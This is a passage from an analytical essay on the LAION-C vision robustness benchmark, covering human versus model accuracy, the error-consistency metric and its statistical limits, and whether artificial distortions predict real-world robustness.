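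The figures for people are less precise than those for models. Each participant saw 600 images, apparently 300 for each of two distortions, so only about six people saw each distortion. One person's score on 300 images has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and choosing the highest of six such scores favours whoever was lucky. People could also get used to a distortion over 300 images, while the models treated every image separately. However, participants may have lost motivation because the bonus required 90% accuracy over a block of 60 images. Few can have reached that, since even the best person on the easiest distortion averaged 78.7%.

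The models' large leads may not come from recognising objects better. When stickers or shapes hide most of an object, a model can still use the visible background, such as water behind a boat. Li and colleagues think this explains some of the correct answers. They also suggest that training on images with missing pieces, which the EVA models had, prepares a network for hidden objects. The results for BEiT-v2, which had similar training, only partly fit this idea. Its larger version does well on stickers (43.8%) but scores 11.8% on geometric shapes, worse than an ordinary ResNet-50.

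GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested on 48,000 of the images, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average person. Their mistakes could be very unlike human ones. When GPT-4o got a sticker image wrong, it typically named something in the stickers rather than the picture underneath. All the models in these results date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current models perform.

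### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different images. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020, not the satellite study with the same short title). It records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will agree by chance, both right or both wrong, on this share of images:

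$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed agreement with this value:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

A κ of 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means they agree no more than chance, and negative values mean they agree less than chance. For observers who are right 80% and 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If they agree on 81% of the images, κ is 0.19/0.38, or 0.5.

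In the 2020 experiments, on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.331 between people and only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Agreement was higher among networks than among people. A low κ is good evidence of different strategies if accuracies are similar, but a high κ doesn't prove the strategies are the same, because different methods can fail on the same images.

The 2021 comparison found some progress, though not in step with accuracy.

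| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Vision Transformer, large | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five test sets where people outperformed the models, but not on the other 12. Training data seemed to shape the errors more than architecture did. On images repainted in the style of artworks, two networks with different architectures, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency (κ) of 0.56, while two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one on repainted images, had a κ of 0.09.

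Noisy Student's low score is partly a result of how κ is calculated. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ with people has to approach 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that any large difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. On the luminance checkerboard, a network with 98.6% accuracy and a person with 53.1% can agree on at most 54.5% of images, which limits κ to about 0.03 however similar their strategies are.

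Klein and colleagues also found that κ is noisy. With 400 images, its 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in 2021. When they recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and models held up, but many differences between individual models did not. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, and ideally a test on which people get about half the answers right. LAION-C comes close to that accuracy, with a human average of 47%.

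### What error consistency shows on LAION-C

Li and colleagues report values between people and models of 0 to 0.4 on LAION-C (their graph's caption gives 0.15 to 0.45), without confidence intervals. They conclude that models use different strategies from people and have not become more human-like.

The values alone only weakly support this. Each image has only one human answer, so nobody knows how well people would agree with each other on these distortions. If agreement between people were also about 0.4, the most consistent models would agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

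Mixing easy and hard images could push κ in the other direction. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers. Suppose two observers are both 95% accurate on easy images and 10% accurate on hard ones, with unrelated errors within each group. Their κ over an equal mixture would be 0.72, because both do worse on the hard images. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating κ separately for each level of distortion. If the LAION-C values do mix levels, people and models differ more than the values suggest.

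The accuracies are more convincing evidence that models and people use different strategies. The best models beat the best people by 35 to 41 points on the checkerboard and geometric shapes but not on mosaics. A system that recognised objects the way people do, only better, should have a more even lead across the distortions.

### Artificial images and unexpected damage

No camera turns a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs, as one LAION-C corruption does, so a LAION-C score may not predict performance outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues reply that the images stand in for unforeseen corruptions, which a deployed model will eventually encounter. They argue that if training data already cover every realistic corruption, only an artificial one can test how a model handles something unexpected.

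The reply assumes that coping with one unfamiliar distortion predicts coping with another. LAION-C's results only partly support this. Networks trained on ImageNet alone score below large pretrained ones on nearly every distortion, which suggests some general ability. But accuracies on geometric shapes and stickers, which both hide the object, have a correlation of only about 0.5 across the 16 vision models with detailed results. The larger version of BEiT-v2 scores 19 points above the huge Vision Transformer on stickers and 53 points below it on shapes. If results differ this much between two ways of covering an object, neither can reliably predict how a model will cope with a failing sensor.

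Averaging over six distortions helps, and the average may be a reasonable way to compare models when nothing is known about the distortions they will face. The case for it would be stronger with evidence that LAION-C scores predict accuracy on real faults absent from the training data better than clean accuracy or ImageNet-C scores do. Li and colleagues don't test this.

Like ImageNet-C, LAION-C loses its value if developers train on its distortions, so Li and colleagues ask people to do so only for analysis. They can't enforce this because the benchmark is public, and its images may end up in future datasets collected from the web.
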